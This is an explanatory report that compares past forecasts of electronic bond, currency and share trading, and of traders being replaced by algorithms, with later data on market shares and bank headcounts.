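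3. Each dealer has a short time to answer with a price. A person may set it, or a program.
4. The investor accepts the best price, or none of them.
5. The winning dealer trades with its own money and now has the bond to resell.

The method works even for a bond that trades once a month, because nobody has to be waiting with an opposite order. It automates the telephone calls and the comparison of prices, but the dealer still has to decide what an unusual bond is worth and whether to risk owning it.

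The weak point is step 2, because every dealer who receives the request learns that someone wants to sell, and those who don't win the trade can act on that information. A London portfolio manager quoted in *A bigger deal in platforms*, who managed around $60 billion of bonds and similar assets, used the main corporate platform mostly for deals under £1 million. With a large holding to sell, the manager said, "you don't necessarily want to go shouting it out in the market".

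Bloomberg's *Wall Street Is Trusting Bots With Biggest Corporate Bond Trades* (2026) reports a Barclays analysis of investment-grade trades of $5 million or more. In data up to the end of 2025, about 35% of these trades went by request for quote or as part of a basket of bonds, up from 7% a little under a decade earlier. The electronic share is a little lower than that 35%, because some basket trades still happen off the platforms. The manager's view held for more than ten years, and about two-thirds of these large trades still take place in other ways.

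### The platforms of 2000

Around 2000, dealers, start-ups and software firms opened bond platforms by the dozen. These are the counts for the United States and Europe in the Bond Market Association's *eCommerce in the Fixed-Income Markets* (2004):

| Type of system | 1997 | 2001 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous matching of orders, much like an exchange | 2 | 25 | 9 |
| Several dealers quoting to investors | 0 | 10 | 16 |
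| One dealer quoting to its own clients | 7 | 19 | 21 |
| Dealers trading with each other | 1 | 15 | 21 |
| Auctions | 1 | 16 | 10 |
| All systems (some belong to two types) | 11 | 79 | 74 |

The number of systems barely fell after peaking at 81 in 2002, but the mix changed a great deal. Nearly two-thirds of the exchange-like systems disappeared within three years, while the systems built around dealers' quotes grew. Decker and colleagues had noticed this by 2002. They judged that the successful platforms used technology to improve the way bond traders did business without trying to change it. Even platforms with money and famous backers could fail. The largest dealers supported BondBook, and their support was supposed to guarantee plenty of trading, but it closed after the attacks of September 2001, when few people wanted to take risks.

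Estimates of how many electronic bond platforms survived vary. Nearly 100 had been announced by the end of 2000, though many never opened, according to WatersTechnology's *The Bond Markets Experienced an Electronic Growth Spurt in 2000*. Its later article *Bond Platforms To Consolidate Further* reports that Meridien Research, a consultancy, estimated the field had shrunk by 70 to 75% in two years and expected only 15 to 20 American systems to remain after about 18 months. But the Bond Market Association still counted 46 systems focused mainly on the United States in 2003. Its list included banks' own websites, and new systems kept replacing those that disappeared, with 11 names dropped and 13 added between the 2001 and 2002 editions. Among platforms where large investors could compare several dealers, only TradeWeb for government bonds and MarketAxess for corporate bonds had credibility by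 then, according to *A bigger deal in platforms*. Those two were still competing for first place in American corporate bonds in 2025.

### Forecasts for the whole bond market

Forecasts from those years were more accurate than the shake-out among the platforms would suggest. In December 2000, *Online Bond Trading* (Lee, 2000) forecast that close to 25% of American bond trading would take place over the internet by 2003. Three years later, Lee estimated that around 25% of all bond trading was electronic. In August 2002, after the shake-out, Celent's *e-Bond Trading in the US* (2002) forecast about 60% by 2007. In April 2008, Celent's *Electronic Bond Trading* (2008) put the share at 57%.

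The professionals were slightly bolder. In the Bond Market Association's *Bond Market Leaders See Continued Growth in Electronic Trading* (2001), nearly 60% of respondents expected electronic trading to exceed 30% of the total within three years, and 28% expected it to exceed half. Only about 15% of those asked replied, and they were the Association's board, committee leaders and conference guests. According to Celent's 2008 summary, electronic volume grew 17% a year from 2003 to 2007, and its share was 30%, apparently in 2003. If the share was 25 or 30% in 2003 and total trading stayed level, that growth would have raised it to 29 to 35% in 2004. So the majority was about right, and the 28% who expected more than half were roughly three years early.

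Celent was judging its own forecast, which is one reason for caution. A bigger reason is that "all bond trading" is mostly trading in Treasuries, the bonds of the US government. According to The DESK's *US rates volatility, e-trading decline in September*, Treasuries traded at about $1,069 billion a day in September 2025. American corporate bonds traded at $51 billion a day that year, and municipal bonds, which states and cities issue, at $14.9 billion. Corporate bonds make up 4.5% of the three together, so moving every corporate bond trade from the telephone to a screen would raise the combined electronic share by at most 4.5 percentage points. A forecast for the whole market could therefore come true while corporate bonds hardly changed, and that is more or less what happened. When Celent measured an electronic share of 57% overall, it had Treasuries at nearly 80% and mortgage securities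 at 32%, with corporate bonds lagging.

### Corporate bonds reach about half

In 2013, 8% of American investment-grade trading was electronic, according to Coalition Greenwich's *In the news* (2026). The newest figures look like this:

| Market | Electronic share of volume |
|---|---|
| Treasuries, October 2026 | 61% |
| Investment-grade corporate bonds, 2025 | just under 50% |
| Investment-grade corporate bonds, June 2026 | 53% |
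| High-yield (riskier) corporate bonds, 2025 | 32% |
| High-yield corporate bonds, June 2026 | 34% |
| Municipal bonds, 2025 | 18.7% |

The Treasury figure is from Jakubowski's *US Treasury electronic trading hits two-year high as volumes surge* (2026), the June figures are from The DESK's *Nearly half of US credit e-traded in June* (2026), and the municipal figure is from Bond Case Briefs' *US Muni Market Expands, Automation Trails* (2026). Different ways of counting probably explain more of the gap between 61% for Treasuries now and Celent's 80% in 2008 than a return to telephone trading does. Even in Treasuries, platforms that match a queue of orders handled only 16% of volume in September 2025, compared with 25% for request for quote.

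Electronic trading of corporate bonds grew in steps. Its share of investment-grade trading was nearly flat from 2015 to 2017 and again from 2019 to 2020, and rose strongly after each pause. Someone fitting an S-curve in 2017 would have had good reason to think the share was near its ceiling. Investors are still cautious. The bond traders and fund managers whom Coalition Greenwich surveyed for a May 2026 study expected electronic trading to gain three percentage points in the next two to three years. The investment-grade share can change by more than that in a single month, and it rose four points between May and June.

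Part of the later growth came from making bonds easier to trade. An exchange-traded fund (ETF) holds a large collection of bonds, and its own shares trade on an exchange all day. The fund's shares can therefore have a queue of orders even when the individual bonds may not. Large dealers can also hand a suitable basket of bonds to the fund in return for new shares, or do the reverse. A dealer who has just bought a few hundred bonds can therefore get rid of them quickly, or sell fund shares as protection against a fall in prices while finding buyers for the bonds one at a time.

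That made it practical to trade whole baskets. In a portfolio trade, the investor sends a list of bonds to one or more dealers, and each quotes a single price for the whole list. The dealer's pricing errors on individual bonds partly cancel. If the errors on n equal holdings are independent and typically of size σ, the error on the basket is typically σ/√n, so a dealer who is typically off by 1% on each of 100 bonds is off by about 0.1% on the basket. In practice the errors are not fully independent, since a whole industry's bonds can be mispriced at once.

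Baskets that once took a day or longer now take 30 minutes or less, according to Kevin McPartland of Coalition Greenwich. In its study, 78% of corporate bond traders used baskets, up from 73% a year earlier. Baskets made up 13.8% of American corporate bond volume in June 2026. If nearly all of that was electronic, they account for more than a quarter of electronic trading in corporate bonds. In the same study, 34% of investment-grade traders and 43% of high-yield traders used ETFs. Troy Kelly, McPartland's co-author, expects those percentages to start falling, because investors who can trade the basket itself have less need for ETFs as a substitute.

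### Currencies

The currency market turned over $9.5 trillion a day in April 2025, according to *Global FX markets when hedging takes centre stage* (2025), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). The BIS serves central banks and surveys this market every three years. Trading between banks automated at a very different speed from trading between banks and customers such as companies and funds.

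Currency trading between banks moved to electronic systems quickly. Reuters and a rival, Telerate, showed prototypes at a dealers' convention in Hawaii in May 1988, according to WatersTechnology's *Reuters, Telerate Go Head-To-Head At Forex 88* (1988). When Reuters opened its matching system, 19 banks made about 70 trades on the first day, according to WatersTechnology's *Reuters Opens Dealing 2000-2 To Thin Volume, Trader Raves*. A group of banks started a competitor, EBS, in September 1993. About 15 months later, EBS put its share of London's brokered spot trading (the immediate exchange of one currency for another) at around 10%, according to FX Markets' *EBS Releases Market Share Figures Showing Gains In London, Singapore*. By 2001 it claimed 60% of brokered spot trading between banks, more than all human brokers combined, according to WatersTechnology's *Electronic Brokers Get 'Best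 Banks' Seal of Approval* (2001). Even if EBS overstated its share, this change was much faster than any in corporate bonds.

Forecasters expected customers to follow. Eaglen's *Directory of Foreign Exchange Trading Systems* reports that the research firm TowerGroup expected about 75% of all currency trading to be electronic by 2002. Optimists cited in Wilkes's *Forex ventures beyond the phone* expected online trading to take 70% of the market by 2004 and 95% by 2012. Celent's *Online Foreign Exchange* (2000) put internet-based trading at about 5% of the total. The trade magazine Bank Systems & Technology reported that Celent still expected this share to reach half by 2004. That implies the share would grow 78% a year.

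The best evidence on customers came from Greenwich Associates (later Coalition Greenwich), which interviewed finance staff at more than 2,700 companies and financial institutions at the end of 2002. Each traded at least $250 million of currencies a year. Online trading had risen from 26% to 32% of total volume in a year, and Greenwich expected it to reach 40% in 2003, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Online Foreign Exchange Trading Is on the Rise* (2003). The actual share was 43%, according to Finextra's *Online FX trading volumes double in 2003* (2004). Finextra attributes that share to institutions that traded online, so the share for all institutions may have been lower. Most of the growth came from existing online customers moving more of their business online.

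Greenwich also reported around 2005 that half of the institutions using foreign exchange had no interest in trading it electronically. The analyst Marenzi disputed this in Bank Systems & Technology, arguing that customers who started would soon do most of their trading that way. Marenzi put the electronic share of trading between dealers and customers at 43% in 2004 and expected 70% by 2007. They disagreed about how far electronic trading would spread, and Greenwich's result looks like the better guide. In April 2025, 59% of all currency trading was electronic, almost the same as in 2022, according to BIS's *The FX trade execution landscape* (2025). That month may be a little unrepresentative, because American tariff announcements had made the market frantic and, according to Lambert's *A More Electronic FX Market?* (2025), people still like to trade by phone when markets get very busy.

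The next table puts the forecasts for both markets beside the nearest available outcome.

| Forecast | Electronic or online share | Nearest outcome | Outcome ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, 2000 | 25% of US bond trading by 2003 | about 25% of bond trading | 1.0 |
| Boldest 28% of the Bond Market Association's respondents, 2001 | over 50% of bond trading by 2004 | 29 to 35% (estimate) | 0.7 at most |
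| Celent, 2002 | 60% of bond trading by 2007 | 57% in early 2008 | 0.95 |
| TowerGroup | 75% of currency trading by 2002 | 32% among large customers | 0.43 |
| Celent on currencies | 50% by 2004 | 43% of dealer-to-customer trading | 0.86 |
| Wilkes's optimists | 70% by 2004 | 43% of dealer-to-customer trading | 0.61 |
| The same optimists | 95% by 2012 | 59% in 2025 | Not reached |
| Greenwich, 2003 | 40% for 2003 | 43% among online traders | 1.08 |

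The currency ratios are rough because the outcomes leave out trading between banks, much of which was already electronic. TowerGroup may have meant to include that trading. But the currency market as a whole had still not reached 75% in 2025, 23 years after TowerGroup's deadline.

### What has to be standard

In 2008 Celent named product standardisation, and the ease of trading it brings, as the main factor in whether a bond trades electronically. In currencies, the standardisation of the contract matters too. One euro is the same as another, yet by Lambert's figures about 71% of spot trading was electronic in 2025, against 56% for forwards (agreements to exchange currencies later at a price fixed now), 56% for swaps (an exchange combined with its later reversal) and 27% for options. A spot trade settles within a couple of days, but a forward exposes each side to the other's possible failure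 for weeks or months, so traders want to know who the other side is, which anonymous trading hides. Customers also want derivatives on their own terms, which they agree by phone. BIS's analysts think notable shifts in swaps and forwards may come within three years, as platforms find ways to handle the credit risk, but they give no figure.

The bond market offers two precedents for automating work that is not standardised. Request-for-quote systems automated the routine work around the dealer's judgment but not the judgment itself, while ETFs and baskets combined thousands of varied bonds into a few standard products. Neither required a program that could value an unusual bond as well as a dealer. Programs that price individual bonds are now spreading, and the rise in large electronic trades since about 2016 suggests that standardisation may matter less than it did. Even so, Coalition Greenwich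 found that fund managers' trading desks are adding a few people, after a year in which corporate bond volume grew 22%.

Different kinds of bonds moved to electronic trading at different times, and people inside a market could not always predict when theirs would. In the Bond Market Association's 2001 survey, 62% of municipal bond respondents thought that 10 to 20% of trades in their market would be electronic by the end of that year. In 2025, 18.7% of municipal bond volume was electronic. The share of trades was probably higher, since small trades tend to move to screens first.

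## Did algorithms eliminate traders by the dates forecast?

In March 2006, as the Chicago pits were losing business to screens, IBM's consulting arm published *The trader is dead, long live the trader!*, a study of what the financial industry would look like in 2015. It contains what is probably the best-known displacement forecast in finance. Survey respondents planned, on average, to cut their traders from forty to four across most product groups.

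### From a survey answer to a headline

IBM and the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, had surveyed 402 business leaders at 296 firms in 61 countries. The firms included banks, fund managers, exchanges and custodians (firms that hold securities for investors). IBM built a financial model for other parts of the study, but the figures of forty and four came from the survey. The executives were describing intentions, as were the British firms that told regulators in 2022 that they planned to adopt machine learning.

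The sentence also comes from a passage about agency trading, in which a firm carries out a client's order for a commission and takes no risk itself. IBM argued that clients who could see prices and trade electronically would stop paying much for this. It expected principal trading, in which the firm risks its own money, to grow from half of the sell side's trading revenue at the end of 2004 to 70% by 2015. So IBM expected only part of the trader's job to shrink.

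That autumn, IBM's *Tackling latency* predicted that for every 40 traders active in a product group, "there will be only four left standing by 2015". Those four would be the stars who took risks and consistently beat the market. The paper was partly an advertisement, since it recommended IBM's own data-processing equipment to firms that wanted to trade faster. It also acknowledged that people had been predicting for 20 years or more that traders would disappear.

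Newspapers and trade magazines then changed which traders the forecast covered. Finextra's *City trading jobs to fall by 90%* applied it to everyone trading in the City of London, though the underlying survey covered 61 countries. Information Age reported it both as the demise of the equity trader and as the loss of 90% of all trading jobs.

Some people in the business objected at once. Laurent's *IBM: Algos to Replace City Traders* quoted Maria Netley, who worked in the team selling Credit Suisse's algorithms and so had no obvious reason to play them down. Netley expected fewer traders but thought algorithms would still need people to operate them, and had a "gut feeling" that the nine-in-ten figure was wrong. Octavio Marenzi, the head of Celent, called the figure "a bit over dramatized". Marenzi expected traders to spend their time designing, testing and improving algorithms, with only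 a slight effect on their number. WatersTechnology's *Algos*, a review of 2006, described the subject as over-hyped but growing.

### How fast the algorithms spread

IBM supported its case with two adoption forecasts from other firms. Goldman Sachs expected automated systems to generate 60% of deals on the London market within 12 months. IBM put their share of trades on the London Stock Exchange at about 40% when it wrote. The forecast implied a large increase for one year. The exchange's automated order book handled only about two-thirds of London trading, so if algorithms traded only there, and all these percentages are measured the same way, their share of the order book would have had to rise from about 60% to 90%. Later figures don't settle whether it did, because most count only high-frequency trading and leave out the algorithms that carry out investors' orders.

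The other forecast, from the research firm TABB Group, covered how American fund managers sent orders to brokers and markets. Electronic orders rose from 52% of the total in 2004 to 69% in October 2005, and the managers expected 80% by 2007. That was a cautious forecast, since the share had just risen 17 points in a year and needed to rise only 11 more in two years. It probably came true within a year or two of 2007. According to a study summarized by CFA Institute (2014), electronic trading became dominant during 2006–2010.

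But TABB's forecast gave little support to IBM's. A person can type an order into a screen as well as read it down a telephone, so an electronic order can still come from a human trader. TABB also expected electronic orders to grow from about 1.2 billion shares a day in 2004 to more than 3.1 billion in 2007. These numbers imply that total orders would rise from 2.3 billion shares a day to 3.9 billion. Because the market was growing so fast, telephone orders would fall only from 1.1 billion to about 0.8 billion, a drop of about 30% in three years.

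Celent was more cautious than either. According to Euromoney's *Trading*, it expected algorithms to account for up to 25% of share trading by 2008, up from 14% in 2004. If it was counting every kind of algorithm, its forecast was much too low for the United States, where high-frequency firms alone accounted for about 60% of volume in 2009. Celent may have meant only the algorithms that funds and brokers use to carry out orders.

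The estimates of high-frequency trading are as follows.

| Market and date | Who estimated | Share of share trading |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2009 | TABB | 61% |
| United States, 2009 | Aite Group, a consultancy | 60 to 65% |
| United States, a few years later | TABB | 51% |
| United States, a few years later | Aite Group | 48 to 50% |
| Europe, after 2014 | Academic researchers | 24 to 43% |

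The TABB figures come from Malakian's *The Industry Needs to Come Together on Policing Itself*, the Aite figures from Markets Media's *Spotlight on HFT Dims*, and the European range from WatersTechnology's *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results*, which also puts the American share at just over half. A higher figure for 2009, 73%, circulated widely, but the banking blogger Skinner (2010) objected to it and preferred the 60% that Reuters reported.

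High-frequency trading's share of trading had peaked, or nearly peaked, while forecasters were still projecting increases. A 2011 projection credited to the SEC and the Boston Consulting Group had the share passing 70% in both the United States and Europe by 2015. The actual share was about 50% in the United States and roughly 20% to 40% in Europe.

High-frequency firms limited their own growth. They profit from small price differences between markets, and as they all bought better equipment they closed those differences faster, which left less profit for each firm. Markets Media also cites rising costs, and notes that growth stalled even though the years after 2010 brought more of the sharp price swings that usually help these firms. The S-curve levelled off at around 60% in the United States, and a forecaster with data up to 2009 had no sign that it would.

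### How many traders were left in 2015

The best running count of staff comes from Coalition, a research firm that later combined with Greenwich Associates. The count covers front-office employees, who bring in revenue, at the largest investment banks.

| Date | Front-office staff, worldwide |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 66,800 |
| 2011 | 69,100 |
| 2016 | 54,800 |
| 2018 | 51,900 |
| Mid-2025 | 51,000 |

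The figures for 2010 and 2018 are from Bloomberg (2018), those for 2011 and 2016 from International Business Times UK (2016), and the latest from Coalition Greenwich. They come from different editions and may use slightly different definitions, so the rise between 2010 and 2011 may not be real. They also count salespeople, researchers and merger advisers together with traders, don't separate London from New York, and start four years after IBM's forecast.

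Still, the figures are good enough to rule out the headline claim that nine in ten traders' jobs disappeared between 2006 and 2016. In 2016 the twelve banks had 37,100 people in the sales and trading of bonds, currencies, commodities and shares. If that was a tenth of the 2006 number, the banks would have had 371,000 such people in 2006 and cut more than 300,000 of them by 2011, when their entire front office had 69,100. Traders may well have lost a larger share of their jobs than salespeople did, but they can't have lost nine in ten across all products unless the banks hired salespeople at a remarkable rate during several years of cuts.

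IBM's forecast of a 90% fall in nine years is equivalent to 23% a year. From 2011 to 2016, staff numbers fell by 7.5% a year on bond, currency and commodity desks and by 2.6% a year on share-trading desks. At those rates, a 90% fall would take about 29 years and 89 years respectively.

IBM's forecast was most accurate for jobs that mostly involved matching orders and quoting prices. By the time of O'Reilly's *Job Insecurity for Traders*, the New York Stock Exchange's specialist firms were cutting staff by 30% or 50% at a time. Marenzi's forecast of "slight" job losses was too low as well, since fixed-income desks lost about a third of their staff in five years. But Marenzi was much closer than IBM on the size of the losses, and was right about what the remaining staff would do.

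In August 2015, a few months before IBM's deadline, TABB made a similar forecast. Its analyst Paul Rowady wrote that the true aim of digital transformation was to stop depending on people to handle tasks wherever possible, and he expected fewer jobs across the industry. According to Business Insider's *The robot revolution is coming for Wall Street traders* (2015), TABB's report also found that financial firms were still spending more than three times as much on people as on hardware, software and data.

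Headcount at the banks has barely changed since 2018. A chart in Reuters' *Shrunken headcount* shows the front-line workforce unchanged from before the pandemic, despite a surge in revenue. Coalition Greenwich expected the banks to earn $259 billion from markets in 2025, the most since 2009, and Oman Observer's *Banks plan trader hiring spree with uplift in business* (2026) reports that they planned to hire. In July 2026 Coalition Greenwich reported that AI was not yet slowing hiring on American share-trading desks. About half of the brokers it surveyed expected to add people who cover clients (52%), trading assistants (48%) and staff who sell algorithms (45%).

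### The crisis, the new rules and the software

Not all of the fall in staff between 2011 and 2016 was due to automation, and comparing desks gives a rough idea of how much was. If software had caused most of the job losses, the desks with the most software should have lost the largest share of their staff. Shares were the most electronic of the big markets, but equities staff fell by only 12%. Staff in fixed income, currencies and commodities fell by 32%, even though corporate bonds still traded mostly by telephone. The comparison is imperfect because automation may have emptied many equities desks before 2011.

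Metro US's *More fixed income business but 7 percent fewer traders at big banks* reports that seven European banks cut their fixed-income front office from 11,650 in 2012 to 8,119 in 2016, a fall of 30%. The article's other totals imply a fall of about a fifth at the five American banks. All twelve could buy the same technology and traded in the same markets, so about ten percentage points of the European fall probably reflect the banks' own troubles. The American banks also faced new rules and poor revenue, so unless they were hiring for other reasons at the same time, software can't have removed much more than a fifth of these jobs in four years.

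Regulation reduced trading jobs partly by moving jobs to other departments. International Business Times counts 15,000 trading and sales jobs lost since 2010, while banks hired heavily in compliance and technology after penalties and settlements of more than $200 billion worldwide. Regulation also affected the four star traders whom IBM had expected to survive, who were to take risks with the firm's money. The Volcker rule, part of the American financial reform law of 2010, barred banks from most trading on their own account.

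The clearest sign of automation is in equities, where the banks' revenue rose by 25% between 2010 and 2015 while staff numbers fell, so falling revenue can't explain the cuts. Revenue per employee rose by roughly 40%. By 2019 the cause of job losses was again less clear. Stock-trading divisions shed 1,500 jobs in a year, which Oman Observer's *Investment banking workforce shrinks globally* attributes to slumping revenue, regulation and high costs.

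Bloomberg's *Currency Traders Get Respite From Job Cuts as Revenue Sinks* (2018) reported that the banks' staff trading the major currencies grew by 1.2% in 2017, after six years of cuts, even though revenue on those desks fell by 21%. A research director at Coalition said the banks were not cutting any further. They may have reached the smallest staff that could run the business, and currency trading was already largely electronic.

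Coalition's figures also leave out people who trade for firms other than the big banks. Some of the work that left the banks went to high-frequency firms and other specialists, which have boomed. The total number of people who trade for a living has probably fallen less than the number at the big banks.

### Goldman Sachs and its 600 traders

In January 2017 Marty Chavez, then Goldman's deputy chief financial officer, told a symposium at Harvard that the firm had "600 humans making markets in U.S. stocks" in 2000. "Today," he said, "we have two people and a lot of software" (Harvard SEAS, *An economy of algorithms*, 2017). MIT Technology Review (2017) spread the story, which has become the standard example of machines replacing traders.

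There is no reason to doubt the two numbers, but people repeat them as if they described all of Goldman's share trading. Making a market means standing ready to buy and sell at posted prices, but MIT Technology Review described the 600 as traders carrying out the orders of large clients, and another page from Harvard SEAS called them "stock traders". Goldman went on employing other equities traders. eFinancialCareers (2020) reported a new round of cuts there, and eFinancialCareers (2025) published a list of the firm's London traders, drawn from the regulator's register, that includes one in exotic share derivatives.

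The story also omits the 200 engineers who, by MIT Technology Review's own account, supported the automated programs. Including them, the total fell by two-thirds, from 600 people to 202. Each engineer replaced about three traders, slightly fewer than the four that Chavez said one engineer could replace in currencies.

Measuring from 2000 may exaggerate the decline. Goldman spent billions that year on Spear, Leeds & Kellogg, which, according to the magazine Financial Advisor, had large numbers of people making markets on the NYSE floor. If the 600 traders Chavez counted include any of them, the acquisition raised his starting figure. But MIT Technology Review places the 600 at Goldman's headquarters, so they may not include the floor staff.

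In 2001 the SEC made exchanges quote prices in pennies instead of fractions of a dollar, which cut the profit a market maker could earn on each share, and in 2007 Regulation NMS took full effect. Financial Advisor reports that Goldman also hesitated over electronic trading, kept its electronic unit in New Jersey apart from the rest of the firm until 2013, and lost ground to high-frequency traders and Morgan Stanley. So part of the fall from 600 traders to two happened because Goldman's software took over their work, and part because Goldman lost business to competitors. As seats emptied, Fortune (2015) reports, the bank squeezed its New York trading operation from three floors onto two.

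Two years after the Harvard talk, Chavez gave a different account in Goldman Sachs' *Marty Chavez Podcast*. He said the number of people working on equities, from traders to the back office, had been "relatively stable" for 20 years. Volumes had grown enormously, commissions had shrunk to a tiny fraction of their old level, and the staff did quite different work. Chavez gave no figures, and Goldman has reasons to prefer this version. But the two accounts are compatible if Goldman replaced most of its market makers with programmers and people selling other services. Chavez also admitted to having "unbelievably sharp and precise visions of the future and terrible timing".

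### What Foresight expected by 2022

In 2011, the British government's Foresight project commissioned a set of papers on computer trading. One of them, *Technology trends in the financial markets*, looks ahead to 2020 or 2022. It was written by three computer scientists, Dave Cliff of Bristol and Dan Brown and Philip Treleaven of University College London. They called it embarrassing to get a precise date wrong and were deliberately vague about timing. They thought the future they described could be achieved in about five years, but would more likely take up to ten.

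One Foresight paper predicted a significant reduction in the staff that large financial institutions needed and a "depopulation of the trading floors", but gave no number. By Coalition's count, the banks' front office shrank by about a quarter between 2011 and the early 2020s, with four-fifths of that fall coming by 2016. That is a significant reduction, but the trading floors were far from empty. Another Foresight paper from the same year went further, speculating that the number of human traders "could fall dramatically over the next ten years", as quoted in Themis Trading's *Attention Human Trader, You Are No Longer Needed* (2011). Finextra reported that the number was "set to" fall dramatically. Press coverage had also made IBM's forecast sound more certain than it was.

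The UK Government's review was more accurate about chips. Some firms had begun to run their trading programs directly on specialised hardware next to an exchange's computers, to avoid the delay of an ordinary processor. The review predicted that such hardware would replace ordinary servers there within the decade. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) lists putting algorithms onto hardware among the normal tools of firms that compete on speed. It analyses nine weeks of messages to the London Stock Exchange in autumn 2015 and finds that about 22% of trading in the 100 largest British companies took place in races to react first. The winner of a typical race was ahead by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, a margin that made competing impossible for a person and hard for an ordinary server.

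The review also describes a particular product, "software-defined silicon" from the British company XMOS. It was supposed to let ordinary programmers, who found other such chips hard to use, customise hardware in days. There is no similar evidence that trading firms adopted it. The review quotes a promotional video by the company's founder, whom it also thanks for comments on a draft.

The paper pointed out that cloud computing, which means renting computers in remote data centres by the hour, would be too slow for high-frequency trading because of the distance. It predicted that firms would use the cloud to design and test strategies instead. The point about speed has held up, since firms still pay to put their machines beside the exchange's. In 2019 Chavez named cloud services among the three things that had transformed the industry. That supports a general move to the cloud, but doesn't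 show what trading firms used it for.

In 2011 most trading algorithms followed fixed rules, with some statistics about past trading volume. The review's boldest prediction was that algorithms would learn from experience and other programs would design and tune them, so trading firms would hire people to write the design programs. It cites laboratory markets from 2001 in which IBM researchers found that two learning algorithms consistently beat human traders. Cliff had invented one of the two at Hewlett-Packard. By 2011, optimization programs could adjust hundreds of settings at once, far too many for a person to tune by hand.

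The forecast was sound about what was technically possible, because the parts already existed, but it was probably early about adoption. Hardly any of the AI uses in the regulators' 2024 survey of British finance were fully autonomous, though the survey covered much more than trading. In spring 2026 Coalition Greenwich interviewed 34 people in electronic share trading at American brokers and concluded that machines still need humans to decide what matters. The interviewees may be a little biased, since the conclusion concerns their own jobs.

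The paper also suggested that emptier trading floors might threaten London. If a trading firm no longer needed a building full of people, another country with cheap land, fast networks, low taxes and good graduates could become the new hub. The paper said there were at least two candidates and added, "One of them begins with C." IBM, though pessimistic about traders, had expected London to remain a key centre. Neither forecast included a measure, so no ratio can be calculated for either. The argument for a threat depended on trading needing very few people, but the banks kept about three-quarters of theirs. By 2018 banks were preparing for a different threat, Brexit, which looked likely to make them duplicate some London jobs elsewhere in Europe.

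| Claim for 2020 to 2022 | Nearest evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Depopulated trading floors | Front-office staff down about a quarter | Right direction, much too strong |
| Specialised chips beside the exchange | Normal in speed races by 2021 | Right, except perhaps for the favoured chip |
| Cloud computing used to design strategies | Goldman credited the cloud with changing the industry by 2019 | Plausible, thin evidence |
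| Self-adapting algorithms designed by machines | 2% of British financial AI uses fully autonomous in 2024 | Probably early |
| London's position under serious threat | Floors did not empty; Brexit was the pressure | No measure to score |

The review's account of why trading floors change slowly fits the headcounts better than its predictions do. According to the review, a manager could have replaced many traders on any floor "pretty much overnight" at any time in the previous five years. But the remaining traders would have taken it as a declaration of war, and would have looked for other jobs or tried to get rid of the manager. So managers automated gradually, as people resigned or moved to other work, and sometimes almost by stealth. Some of those who wanted to go faster found it easier to leave the bank, start a high-frequency fund and compete with their old employer.

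## Did quant funds and AI displace human fund managers?

Most of the traders IBM expected to disappear were carrying out fund managers' decisions. Some people expected computers to take over those decisions too. In *The Ultimate Money Machine*, the June 2007 cover story of the magazine Bloomberg Markets, Kelly (2007) interviewed the scientists who were trying to make this happen.

### "One day" and "eventually"

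Michael Kearns, a computer scientist who worked part-time for the investment bank Lehman Brothers, told Kelly that AI would one day outsmart human stock pickers. Kathleen McKeown of Columbia University imagined an electronic version of the investor Warren Buffett that could answer almost any question about investing. Michael Thiemann, who was building a computerized hedge fund, compared Wall Street's traders to the loan officers who lost their jobs when American banks began scoring customers on their credit histories.

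Only McKeown came close to giving a date. She hoped that, perhaps within a few years, her program would write a few paragraphs or pages in reply to a question such as "What if there's an earthquake in Indonesia?" ChatGPT could do that by the end of 2022, roughly a decade later than she had hoped.

Kelly also spoke to doubters. Brian Hamilton, who ran a financial software company, pointed out that the rules of chess never change, whereas almost anything can move a market, from a hurricane to a war. Vasant Dhar of New York University said the forecasting models he built had been right about the next month's stock prices 61% of the time since 2002, but he doubted that thinking computers would displace human traders anytime soon.

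The article's only firm number was about executing orders. The consultancy Aite Group expected programs to drive half of American share trades by 2010, up from a third in 2006. That was too low, since Aite later estimated that high-frequency firms alone accounted for 60 to 65% in 2009.

Eight years later, claims about choosing investments were bolder but no easier to check. In 2015 David Siegel, co-founder of the quant firm Two Sigma, told a conference that people would "eventually" lose to machines at investing, and that "no human investment manager will be able to beat the computer", according to Forbes' *Top Quant Hedge Funds Stand Out With Good 2015*. QA Financial reports that at another event he said AI had nothing resembling common sense and would solve only certain problems. Both statements can be true, because his prediction had no deadline.

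By 2017 news outlets were reporting that quants had taken over Wall Street. In May a Wall Street Journal article recalled old predictions that data-driven traders would become the kings of Wall Street and added, "That day has arrived" (quoted in Crossing Wall Street's *The Quants Are Taking Over*). A month later Bloomberg ran the headline "The U.S. Stock Market Belongs to Bots". The World Economic Forum's *Why AI hasn't taken over the financial markets. Yet* (2019) cites both articles' headlines and disputes them.

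### Trading a lot and owning a little

The Journal's evidence was that quant hedge funds made 27% of American share trades by investors, up from 14% in 2013, according to TABB. Their share of the money invested was changing much more slowly.

| Date | Quant funds' share of hedge-fund assets |
|---|---|
| About 2009 | 25% |
| End of 2014 | 26% |
| Early 2017 | about 30% |
| 2019 | 30% |

The first and last figures come from the data firm HFR, reported in The Economist's *The stockmarket is now run by computers, algorithms and passive managers* (2019). The 2014 figure is from *Man vs. Machine* (Harvey, Rattray and colleagues, 2017), which sorted the funds by its own method. The 2017 figure is from Wolf Street's *Will Quant Funds Trigger the Next Stock Market Crash?*, which put quant funds at $932 billion. At a rise of five percentage points every ten years, quant funds would reach half of hedge-fund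 assets in about 2059. The Economist thought the figures understated the shift, because traditional firms had also begun to use quantitative methods and four of the five largest hedge-fund firms had started out as quants.

Harvey and colleagues offer a reason for the slow growth. In their experience, some of the largest hedge fund investors partly or entirely avoided computer-run funds because they found them hard to understand or believed that a system trained on past data was bound to do worse.

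The trading share may also have stopped growing soon after the headlines. The Economist puts it at 18% of institutional trading in 2010 and 36% in 2019. The Journal's 27% included trades by individuals, who made about 29% of the total according to Axios' *Why Wall Street still needs human traders*. Excluding those trades raises the 27% to about 38% of institutional trading in 2016, slightly more than the 2019 figure. The estimates come from different editions of TABB's data, so small differences between them mean little, but continued rapid growth would still be visible.

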